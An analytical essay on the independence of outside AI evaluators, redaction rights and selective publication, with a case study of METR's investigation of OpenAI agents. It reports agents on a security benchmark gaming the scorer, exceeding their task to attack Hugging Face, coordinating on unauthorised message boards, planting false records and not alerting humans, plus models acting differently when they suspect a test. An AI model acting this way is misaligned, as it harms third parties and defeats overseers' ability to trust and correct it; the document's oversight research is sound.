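METR says the unflattering claims it left out were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. By that standard, METR should have kept any well-supported claim, even if it was only marginally relevant, and any highly relevant claim, even if it needed careful wording. The rule is reasonable, but only METR knows how it applied the rule in each case.

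METR replied to these concerns that it stood by its claims and conclusions. The published findings support that to some extent, because they include conclusions that companies would have had good reason to suppress if they could. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones. It also reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them.

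### What readers can learn from a redaction summary statement

Readers of a redacted report may worry that the missing passages might contradict its conclusions. METR addressed this in a redaction summary statement, writing that, apart from gaps noted in the report, none of the four companies had removed anything "important to our conclusions".

METR had seen the information that the companies removed. If a company had deleted the one fact that made its agents look dangerous, METR could have issued a qualified statement or noted the gap in the text. A reader who trusts METR's judgement and honesty can therefore be fairly confident that the redacted information would not change the answer to METR's question.

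But METR explicitly noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not qualify its statement to reflect this. A reader cannot tell from the statement how much is missing, which company removed it or how persuasive it would have been.

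Whether removed information is relevant also depends on the reader's question. Suppose a company removed a description of how long its staff took to notice a misbehaving agent. METR might have had enough other evidence to reach the same conclusion about rogue deployments, but a potential customer or a legislator writing rules on incident response might consider the missing description more important than anything else in the report.

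Companies can also keep information from the public without redacting it. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated R&D relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration, and only summarized the results. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company and tried to mark where it had influenced the review. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave out the underlying evidence. A reader who knew only that the report had no such redactions could easily have overestimated how much of the evidence was public.

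An assessor cannot vouch for documents it never received. A redaction summary statement covers only the step from the assessor's files to the public report. The assessor has to investigate separately whether the company gave it a fair selection of records.

### Rules that evaluators set for themselves

Developers reasonably fear that evaluators will leak secrets, and an evaluator that works with several rival developers could accidentally pass on know-how. Evaluators have adopted their own rules to reassure them. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels and gives every unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers working on an evaluation may see what the model writes.

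These rules also limit what METR's staff say outside their reports. They may comment on a developer using only public information, and METR tells them to avoid sweeping statements, such as that a company has nothing close to a certain capability. METR's list of easy mistakes includes betting on public prediction markets about subjects on which staff may have inside knowledge, and confirming that METR lacks access to a model, because a listener could then work out which models it does have. Staff who know a lot about a developer may therefore have to say less about it in public than a well-informed outsider could.

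Groups that evaluate AI have also begun to write common standards. AEF-1, a general standard from the AI Evaluator Forum to which METR contributed, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that one condition is enough technical access to assess the characteristics being tested. They expect emerging standards to reduce the time that companies and evaluators spend negotiating terms. They also point out that AEF-1 does not specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access, so a developer could argue that a limited version is enough.

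The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a different relationship with developers because it is part of a government. It tests models before and after release. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes the institute as an independent technical partner to the labs that tells them about dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards so that they can fix them. AISI also shares findings with national security partners and with policymakers in Britain, the United States and other countries, so the public is only one of its audiences. It says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive.

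| Arrangement | Access | Use of the findings | Limits for outside readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Internal models, raw chain of thought and non-public records | METR writes the public report; companies control the release of their own non-public facts | Silent exits; METR notes only the redactions it considers highly relevant |
| AEF-1 | Enough technical access to assess the characteristics under test | Evaluators and companies can use it as a common basis for agreeing terms | It does not specify when each kind of access is necessary |
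| UK AI Security Institute | Advanced models before and after release | AISI informs governments and helps developers improve their models | AISI withholds some methods and research objectives |

When an AISI publication omits details, the reason may be national security, a developer's secrets or both, and readers often can't tell which. UK AISI summarises a proposal from its Canadian counterpart under which evaluators would clearly state their purpose and methods but withhold hazardous details, such as data on chemical weapons or instructions for defeating safeguards. Withholding test data also prevents developers from training on it, deliberately or by accident. In another summary, UK AISI describes what evaluators should share as still an open question.

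### What a group gives up by refusing all terms

A group that accepts no conditions keeps full control of its report and can let its staff speak freely, but it usually has to wait for a model's release and then test the version every customer can use. Charnock and colleagues point out that the safeguards on a released product can hide what the model can do, and that limits on use may prevent the group from running enough tests for a statistically reliable result. They add that the public has already been exposed to any dangerous capability the group finds.

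Charnock and colleagues divide the access that a developer can offer into three levels:

- At the first level, evaluators can question the model before release and read its answers, sometimes with its reasoning. They get basic information about the system, which may include a simple yes or no about the company's own tests. METR, for example, once received OpenAI's attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.
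- The next level lets evaluators fine-tune the model, observe some of its internal activity and see the probabilities behind its choice of words. They also learn how the company ran its own evaluations.
- At the deepest level, evaluators can inspect and alter the model's internal activity. They also receive full internal evaluation reports and detailed information about the training data.

Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces false negatives, where evaluators miss a dangerous ability. It can also reduce false positives, because evaluators have the context to recognise a misleading result. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the security risk, for instance by keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators work there.

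A developer can also weaken an evaluation considerably by limiting how long evaluators have access, even if it doesn't change the report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators on short schedules usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

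The strongest evidence for deeper access comes from models that can recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on o3. When the researchers removed passages in which the model speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers had to edit the model's reasoning as it worked, which ordinary users cannot do. An outsider who ran the same test without that access would have recorded the better behaviour and had no reliable way to tell how much of it depended on the model suspecting a test.

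Reading the chain of thought is not always enough either. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs that the model recognised a test without saying so at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for recognition it stated. Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to that of the company's own testers, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from such a rule, but the measurements support its claim that evaluators with ordinary access can miss important behaviour.

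A research group loses less by refusing a developer's terms when the developer has released the model's weights. Anyone can fine-tune such a model and study its internal activity without permission, so the group can do much of the work that Charnock and colleagues place at the deepest level of access. It still cannot see the developer's private test results, incident records or unreleased models.

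For other models, a group that wants deeper access may have to give the developer more control over its report. Under contracts like OpenAI's, the more a conclusion relies on non-public material, the more power the developer has to block it. The three levels cover access to the model, information about it and time for testing, but not the right to publish. A developer could offer the deepest level and still keep the right to approve every result, so a group has to negotiate its publication rights separately, before it sees anything it might want to publish.

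## What did the Hugging Face investigation show about working on a developer's terms?

On 29 July 2026, METR agreed terms with OpenAI for investigating an attack by the company's AI agents. Three researchers started work at OpenAI's offices that evening: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR.

The attack grew out of OpenAI's run of ExploitGym, a security benchmark in which an AI agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. The benchmark's creators estimate that the intended break-in is impossible for 30% to 40% of the target programs, and many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer.

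According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them, and METR found none that tried to alert a human. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records that agents had planted, which were all small tests as far as METR could tell.

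OpenAI had obvious reasons to dislike these findings, but it let METR publish them. Its terms affected how much the researchers could learn and how much of their evidence the public could see.

### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said a model had first gained administrator access to an internal software repository on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts supported the date of that last attack. But OpenAI had said at Black Hat, a security conference, that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The researchers could not examine either activity.

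The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations like this one, including what the agents did, why they did it and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark itself had contributed. That question was fair, given how many of the tasks were impossible, but its answer could shift some of the blame away from OpenAI's models.

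METR had wanted a broader investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that investigators identify the motives behind an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. At OpenAI, the researchers could study the agents' motives but not how training had produced them. They also could not investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

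OpenAI supplied data on request but did not let the researchers search its systems directly. The researchers also could not query the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not test how it would behave under different conditions. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

METR could describe the general scope and terms of the engagement, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. METR left out one excerpt because it was not sure enough of the meaning to paraphrase it. The agents wrote in a terse private shorthand, and readers cannot check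 METR's interpretation without the original words.

Some redactions also removed part of an argument. METR estimated that technical resets had left 7.5% of the agents' activity out of its data. It wrote that this figure was probably too high, but OpenAI redacted the explanation. In its redaction summary statement, METR still judged that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

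OpenAI's comments went beyond secrets and factual errors, and METR edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR may have agreed with every suggestion, and some probably made a long and complicated report easier to follow. But moving a finding from the summary to an appendix can make readers give it much less weight, even when the wording stays the same. An appendix to the report lists OpenAI's comments or redactions on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August but does not show how the text changed.

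METR followed its usual rule of taking no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits in six days. It needed the credits to run AI agents that read the transcripts, which were often millions of tokens long.

### From two days to six

OpenAI had planned for two days of work on its premises. The researchers started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200 others and, late on the final day, a full copy of the main message board. In their first report, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had put the data together or how much was missing.

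On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a list of the data they needed to settle the matter, and offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI chose the second option, saying the full data would take much longer to assemble, and invited them back for two more days.

During this second visit, the researchers measured how much of the activity was missing from their transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then gathered almost 1,200 transcripts using a simple search that the researchers could check, and invited the researchers back. On this third visit, they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that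 had produced them and found a likely author for six more.

The extra data changed the findings. The researchers discovered only on their third visit that agents had successfully planted false records. They also corrected their reading of "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages. They had taken it for a stage in a group project, but it usually referred to an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. If the investigation had ended on schedule, the public account would have been less complete and partly wrong, but still described as independent.

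OpenAI deserves credit for supplying evidence that strengthened an unwelcome report. But the researchers had no right to return, and a less cooperative company could have held them to the original two days. METR intended to describe the missing data publicly, which probably helped by giving OpenAI a reason to supply it.

Six days was still very little time for three people, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. These analyst agents produced well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it used stolen credentials and gave its work an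 innocent label. METR saw no sign that the model had lied to it, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

### Criticism of the arrangement

Critics have good reasons not to call this an independent investigation. OpenAI chose the period, selected the first transcripts, decided what the public could read and supplied the AI model that examined most of the evidence. The researchers also depended on its goodwill for further visits, higher usage limits and any invitation to investigate the next incident. OpenAI could then take credit for allowing outside scrutiny. Many of these critics blame OpenAI rather than the researchers, who disclosed the restrictions themselves.

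The exchange of information was also unequal. OpenAI used the researchers' work in its own account of the incident, but the researchers did not see that account before publication and could not check its claims. Both reports came out on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's at 37 pages and METR and Redwood's at 91. METR explicitly said that it had not tried to confirm OpenAI's report, but a reader could easily assume that the longer report did so.

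METR addressed some of this criticism in a footnote. As in the *Frontier Risk Report*, it acknowledged that its relationships with companies had influenced its decisions but stood by its conclusions. It was also concerned that its work might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and this affected its drafting, editing and handling of redactions.

### When a restricted report is better than none

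METR's concern about deterrence is reasonable while such investigations are voluntary. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research group GovAI, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out that developers that invite evaluators take on legal and reputational risks they could avoid by refusing. They cite the case of the bank Capital One, which hired a security consultant to study a data breach. A federal court later ordered the bank to hand over the consultant's report. A developer's lawyers could well advise against letting outsiders write down what went wrong.

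But if evaluators soften their reports to keep receiving invitations, each invitation becomes less useful to the public. The argument for softening reports also has no obvious limit, because almost any damaging finding could discourage a developer from inviting evaluators again. METR disclosed that this concern had influenced its decisions but did not say which ones, so readers can't tell how far it went. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers need procedures to manage these risks, but argue that developers will have to bear much of the risk, because an assessment that could never reveal impropriety would provide no assurance.

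Within weeks of the report, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic promised outsiders deeper access. This is evidence against the deterrence argument, but it is weak because both companies were under pressure after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and a harsher report might have had a different effect.

The outside report is most fairly compared with OpenAI's own account, which is what the public would otherwise have had. The report was clearly not reassuring. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* suggested in response to that week's disclosures that the industry should perhaps slow down. Cotra was also able to give her personal view in Planned Obsolescence, where she called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. The restrictions evidently did not prevent the public from learning that something serious had happened.

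These terms give readers a reason to treat the damaging and comforting findings differently. OpenAI had no motive to add damaging claims, so the number of agents that joined the attack is credible even though OpenAI controlled the text. The comforting findings need more caution. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents had tried to hide from humans, but it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search for them and could not rule out stronger examples. METR also found no agent that had managed to rewrite its earlier records, but the search stopped at 13 July, and by 19 July agents had gained much more control over OpenAI's systems.

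A restricted report is useful if it adds evidence that the developer would not have published alone and if its authors disclose what they could not examine. METR's report met both conditions, but it could still do harm if people treated it as a complete investigation. A legislator who did so might never ask about the unauthorised message boards in May or the agents' later activity inside OpenAI, and those events may reveal more about the company's safeguards than the attack on Hugging Face does.

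### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow AI progress and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a developer, with access like that of its employees. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such a team on an ongoing basis, whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised similar access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

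Under Amodei's plan, a developer could redact information that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. This power is narrower than the one OpenAI had in August, but commercial sensitivity could cover a great deal. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited the excerpts to thirty, and Amodei's rule might well have allowed the same decision.

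The AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard, also endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for them. As Charnock and colleagues summarise them, evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and any reward that depends on the result. The investigation at OpenAI largely met the financial conditions, but it did not meet the condition on editorial control if that includes deciding which evidence to show readers.

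Charnock and colleagues judge OpenAI's terms similarly. They praise the report's detail but say that future agreements need clearer commitments about what evaluators will disclose and a guarantee that developers cannot block their findings. They propose that evaluators share each report before publication with the developer, who could point out factual errors and request narrow redactions. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would publish a separate response listing the recommendations it accepted, how it plans to carry them out, and why it rejected the others.

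These reports would appear at least every three months. This would keep them current as a company's models and safeguards changed, and make it harder for a developer to invite evaluators only when it expected a good result. The evaluators would work inside the company continuously, with the same access as its own risk assessors. They would cover at least the monitoring of the company's internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of its models (whether they pursue the goals their developer intended). If the company refused a request for information, it would have to explain why.

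Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to have a way to escalate a serious problem if the developer ignores it. They note that METR described no such procedure in its report on the pilot at Anthropic in March, although Anthropic fixed one monitoring bug within a day. Under their proposal, every finding would go to a named senior employee responsible for safety. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In exceptional cases evaluators could write to a government body, but they concede that this will be difficult to arrange while assessments are voluntary.

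A permanent team could become too close to its hosts. Like Brundage and colleagues, Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods, and they cite a US law that makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they have examined. They also suggest rotating evaluators between reviews, or having colleagues who work outside the company check the findings.

### METR's team at Anthropic

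The terms were still in dispute in October. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

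The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems. The arrangement is much closer to GovAI's proposal than OpenAI's was:

| Term | OpenAI investigation, July and August | GovAI's proposal | METR's team at Anthropic, from October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Seven questions about one incident | At least agent monitoring, agent controls and model alignment | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
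| Access | Data that OpenAI supplied on request | The same as internal risk assessors | Roughly the same as internal risk assessors, but without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Redaction | Any non-public information beyond the scope and terms | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Narrow categories fixed in advance |
| What evaluators may say about redactions | Whether OpenAI removed anything important to their conclusions, and descriptions agreed with OpenAI | Whether the redactions affect their conclusions | Whether they think the redactions were justified |
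| Time | Six days | Continuous, with reports at least quarterly | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge |

METR's right to criticise redactions could be particularly useful because Anthropic would have to weigh the benefit of each redaction against the chance of a public complaint. METR cannot reveal what Anthropic removed, but it can tell the public that the company had no good reason to remove it. METR had tried to agree with OpenAI on how to describe what was missing.

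Excluding model architecture may cause problems. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators can also work for other companies, and Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details after an internal review if the stakes justify it. OpenAI similarly redacted context about how its research model had been trained and used. Evaluators may need this kind of information to explain why a model misbehaves, but it is also what rivals would most like to have.

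The rules against leaks may also make it harder to keep evaluators from getting too close to the developer. METR's embedded team works separately from the rest of the organisation, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but limits the checks by colleagues outside the team that Charnock et al. recommend. METR could still ask those colleagues to review a finished report, but they would not see the evidence behind it.

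Anthropic does not offer these terms to everyone. According to Infobae, Anthropic says outside evaluators of its most advanced models should meet four conditions, including freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio is currently reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but this review does not meet that condition because Anthropic still has to approve publication. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. It may be more cautious here because publishing the wrong detail about these weapons could be dangerous.

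In mid-October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described OpenAI's version as a promise. If OpenAI offers METR a similar arrangement, METR's small staff may struggle to cover both. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people are enough even for one developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The experience at OpenAI partly supports him, because three people there had to hand most of their reading to an unreliable AI model after a single incident.

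Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, which cannot choose its examiners or send them away, Anthropic chose METR, and the six METR employees are there because Anthropic agreed to have them.

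## Why might a developer's power to block reports mislead the public?

METR and Redwood Research could at least tell readers that OpenAI had limited what they saw and published. When a developer blocks a whole report, readers get no such warning and may assume that the reports they do see are typical. The public record can then badly understate how often outsiders find problems, even if every published report is accurate. This is the main argument against giving developers the right to approve reports.

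### An invented example

Suppose outside groups carry out 100 assessments and find serious problems in 30 of them. Developers block 80% of these unfavourable reports, so 24 stay unpublished and 6 come out. Developers have no reason to block the 70 favourable reports, but 20% of them lapse for ordinary reasons, such as an author changing jobs, and 56 come out. The public sees 62 reports, of which 6 (about 10%) are unfavourable, so serious problems look about a third as common as they are. Of the 38 assessments with no published report, 24 (about 63%) had found a serious problem.

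These numbers are invented, but the same calculation works with others. Let p be the share of assessments that find a serious problem, b the share of those that developers block, and q the share of favourable assessments that lapse. Then:

Unfavourable share of published reports = p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

Share of silent cases that hid a problem = pb / [pb + (1 − p)q]

The table keeps the true rate at 30 in 100 and changes how many reports disappear.

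| Unfavourable reports that disappear | Favourable reports that disappear | Reports the public sees | Unfavourable reports among them | Silent cases that hid a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 62 | 6 (10%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| 50% | 20% | 71 | 15 (21%) | 15 of 29 (52%) |
| 20% | 20% | 80 | 24 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| None | 50% | 65 | 30 (46%) | None of 35 |

If reassuring reports and reports of serious problems are withheld at the same rate, the public sees fewer reports but still sees them in the right proportion. The last row could describe a group that is independent of any developer but leaves half of its reassuring results unpublished because they seem dull. Its readers would think serious problems were about one and a half times as common as they are. A group founded to warn people about AI could easily start doing this, so removing the developer's veto does not guarantee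 a balanced record.

A developer that can block reports can mislead the public about a single model by arranging several assessments and releasing only the best. Blocking the others does not make the released report false, and readers can still believe competent assessors who write that the model passed their test. But suppose the model has a dangerous flaw, and each assessment has an even chance of missing it. With three independent assessments, the developer has a seven in eight chance of getting at least one clean report.

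A blocked finding can still do some good, because the developer learns about the problem and may fix it. But customers and legislators do not find out about the problem, so they cannot check whether any fix worked.

### What silence reveals

If the groups in the example announced all 100 assessments at the start, the public could count the 38 missing reports. Even without knowing why those reports were missing, readers could work out that between 6 and 44 of the assessments had found serious problems, and they would know which developers to ask about them.

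Without the announcements, readers cannot distinguish a blocked report from an assessment that never took place. Suppose nobody assessed another 300 models, and 30% of these also have serious problems. The public then sees 338 models without a report, of which 114 (about 34%) have a serious problem. That is close to the 30% rate for all models, so a missing report is barely a warning. If the assessments were announced, readers could distinguish the 38 models whose missing reports are suspicious from the 300 that nobody assessed.

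Announcements would also give developers with favourable results a reason to make sure their reports came out, since people would otherwise suspect a serious problem. If this halved the number of favourable reports that lapsed, from 14 to 7, the share of silent cases in which there was a problem would rise from 63% to 77%. Developers with minor problems might then prefer publishing to staying silent.

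Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981. As *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains, sellers of better products gain by publishing truthful information that sellers of worse products cannot match. The argument depends on laws against fraud or some other means of preventing false claims, which in AI could be an outside assessor.

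Another invented example shows how unravelling works. Assessors grade 100 companies from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with 20 companies at each grade, and everyone knows that each company has a grade. If all the companies stay silent, the public treats each as a 3, the average. Companies with a 4 or 5 therefore publish their grades. The average among the silent companies falls to 2, so those with a 3 publish too. The average then falls to 1.5, and those with a 2 publish. Only the companies with a 1 remain silent, so the public can infer that any silent company has a 1.

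The process stops early if outsiders do not know which companies have grades. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, managers sometimes have no information to disclose, and investors cannot tell when. Suppose that only 50 of the 100 companies have grades, 10 at each level, and that the other 50 would average a 3. Companies with a 1 or 2 can hide among the ungraded ones. The average among the 70 silent companies is about 2.6, so a company with a 3 still gains by publishing, but a company with a 2 does not. Outsiders would also expect a silent company with a 1 to be about a 2.6.

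The silent exit in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* created a similar uncertainty about who had taken part.

Announcing every assessment would help, but readers would still have to notice that a report was missing and think about why. A developer may block a report because the findings are embarrassing, or because it contains trade secrets or instructions that would help someone build a weapon, and readers cannot tell which.

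The strongest objection to announcements is that they could discourage developers from taking part. If the developers with most to hide refused at the start, the public record might be no more representative than before. Groups could publish a list of the companies they had invited, though refusing an invitation reveals less than blocking a finished report. Whether announcements are worthwhile depends partly on how many developers would refuse, which is hard to predict while assessments are voluntary.

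### Missing antidepressant trials

Researchers can measure selective publication in medicine because drug companies have to give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all their mid- and late-stage trials to get a drug approved. Turner and colleagues used FDA reviews to identify 74 studies of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, then searched medical journals for the same studies (*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, 2008).

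The FDA had judged 38 of the studies positive, and journals published 37 of these. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, journals published only 14, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. Because 22 of the 23 missing studies were unfavourable, a doctor who knew that a study existed but could not find it in a journal could have guessed its result almost every time.

Even published studies could mislead. In a 2022 update, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues counted 37 negative trials in the older group and found that journals had reported only 4 of them in a way that agreed with the FDA. The drugs outperformed placebos, but the journal articles exaggerated the benefit by about a third. On a standard scale for comparing treatments, the average effect was 0.41 in the articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data.

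The update also covered 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones, so accurate reporting of negative trials rose from 11% to 47%. The exaggeration of the drugs' average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05 and disappeared when the analysis included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

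Much of this improvement may be due to a policy of publicly registering trials in advance. In 2004 leading medical editors said they would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it before it began. A 2007 US law required registration for many trials and led to a public database of results. Turner and colleagues think such policies played a major role, but note that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the change anyway. Compliance also remained poor, and companies had run up more than $5 billion in fines that the authorities had not collected.

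These studies show how badly selective publication can distort a body of evidence, but they do not isolate the effect of a company's veto. Researchers may also choose not to submit a disappointing result, or journals may reject it. FDA records show that a study went unpublished, but not who was responsible.

### Delay, wording and self-censorship

Contracts provide more direct evidence of companies' power. Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006), in *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, examined the plans for 44 company-initiated trials in Denmark from 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the company owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 contained other restrictions. In 16 trials the company could see results as they accumulated, and in another 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. The published trial reports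 did not mention any of this. Gøtzsche and colleagues found similar restrictions in 44 plans from 2004.

Authors do not always correctly describe the restrictions on what they can publish. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, studied trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of 456 trial plans that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) let the company block a manuscript or at least review it. The researchers had intended to count these two powers separately, but the wording was often too ambiguous. They also compared 268 plans with the resulting articles, 197 (74%) of which did not mention the agreement. Twenty-five articles suggested that there were no restrictions, but 18 of their plans contained some.

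AI evaluators' statements about their own independence could be equally unreliable. METR describes its terms in unusual detail, but readers can rarely check such descriptions against the contracts.

Restrictions can also delay reports that are eventually published. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, used freedom of information requests to study 42 Danish trials from 2012 and 2013, and found that the company could delay publication in 21 of them. A delay of a few months may do little harm when doctors will prescribe a drug for decades. But AI developers replace their models so often that the same delay could keep a warning from the public until most users had moved to another model.

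In 13 of the 42 trials, the researchers had to comply with the company's comments. A company with this power can soften a report without blocking it. It may not need to change the findings, because authors can make an unwelcome result easy to miss. Turner and colleagues give an example from two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine, neither of which had shown a significant benefit. The only article about them combined their results and used a different method of handling patients who dropped out, which produced a significant result. It highlighted this result in its summary and gave the two nonsignificant results on the fifth page of the results section.

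Evidence from medicine also suggests that company involvement affects authors' conclusions. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers, compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions were also 17% less likely to agree with their results, although this comparison came from only six papers. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

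The review found no sign that sponsored studies were worse by most standard measures of quality, and they did better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment). Checking a study's methods may therefore not reveal a sponsor's influence. But the review compared studies by funding source, not by whether the sponsor had approval rights. Sponsors might also get better results partly because they choose easier questions or test more promising products.

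Self-censorship is harder to measure than delay or binding comments. An author who expects a developer to object may leave out a finding before anyone asks. If this removes unfavourable findings, it has the same effect as a higher value of b in the formula, even if the developer blocks nothing. A veto that was never used may therefore still have affected what was published. Studies of contracts cannot show whether it did, because they cover what companies were allowed to do and not what authors chose to leave out.

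Even when no company has a veto, authors can show the same caution because they need to stay on good terms with developers, as METR acknowledged about its *Frontier Risk Report*. Removing a developer's right to approve reports would reduce the pressure on authors but not eliminate it.

### The medical editors' rule

Medical editors tried to solve the problem through a joint policy. In *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability* (first issued in 2001; website version 2007), the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) said the editors would not review or publish articles from studies in which the sponsor alone controlled the data or could withhold publication. They accepted that a sponsor might need 30 to 60 days to read a manuscript and apply for patents.

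The rule therefore lets a company protect its legitimate commercial interest in an invention without stopping researchers from reporting that the invention is dangerous. AI developers could similarly have a short period to identify trade secrets, without a right to approve the findings. The two cases differ, though, because a company can safely reveal an invention after applying for a patent, while a trade secret loses its value once it is public.

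The editors also explained that researchers accepted bad terms because the sponsor could find another team if they refused. If all leading journals declined to publish studies done under such terms, sponsors would have less reason to demand them.

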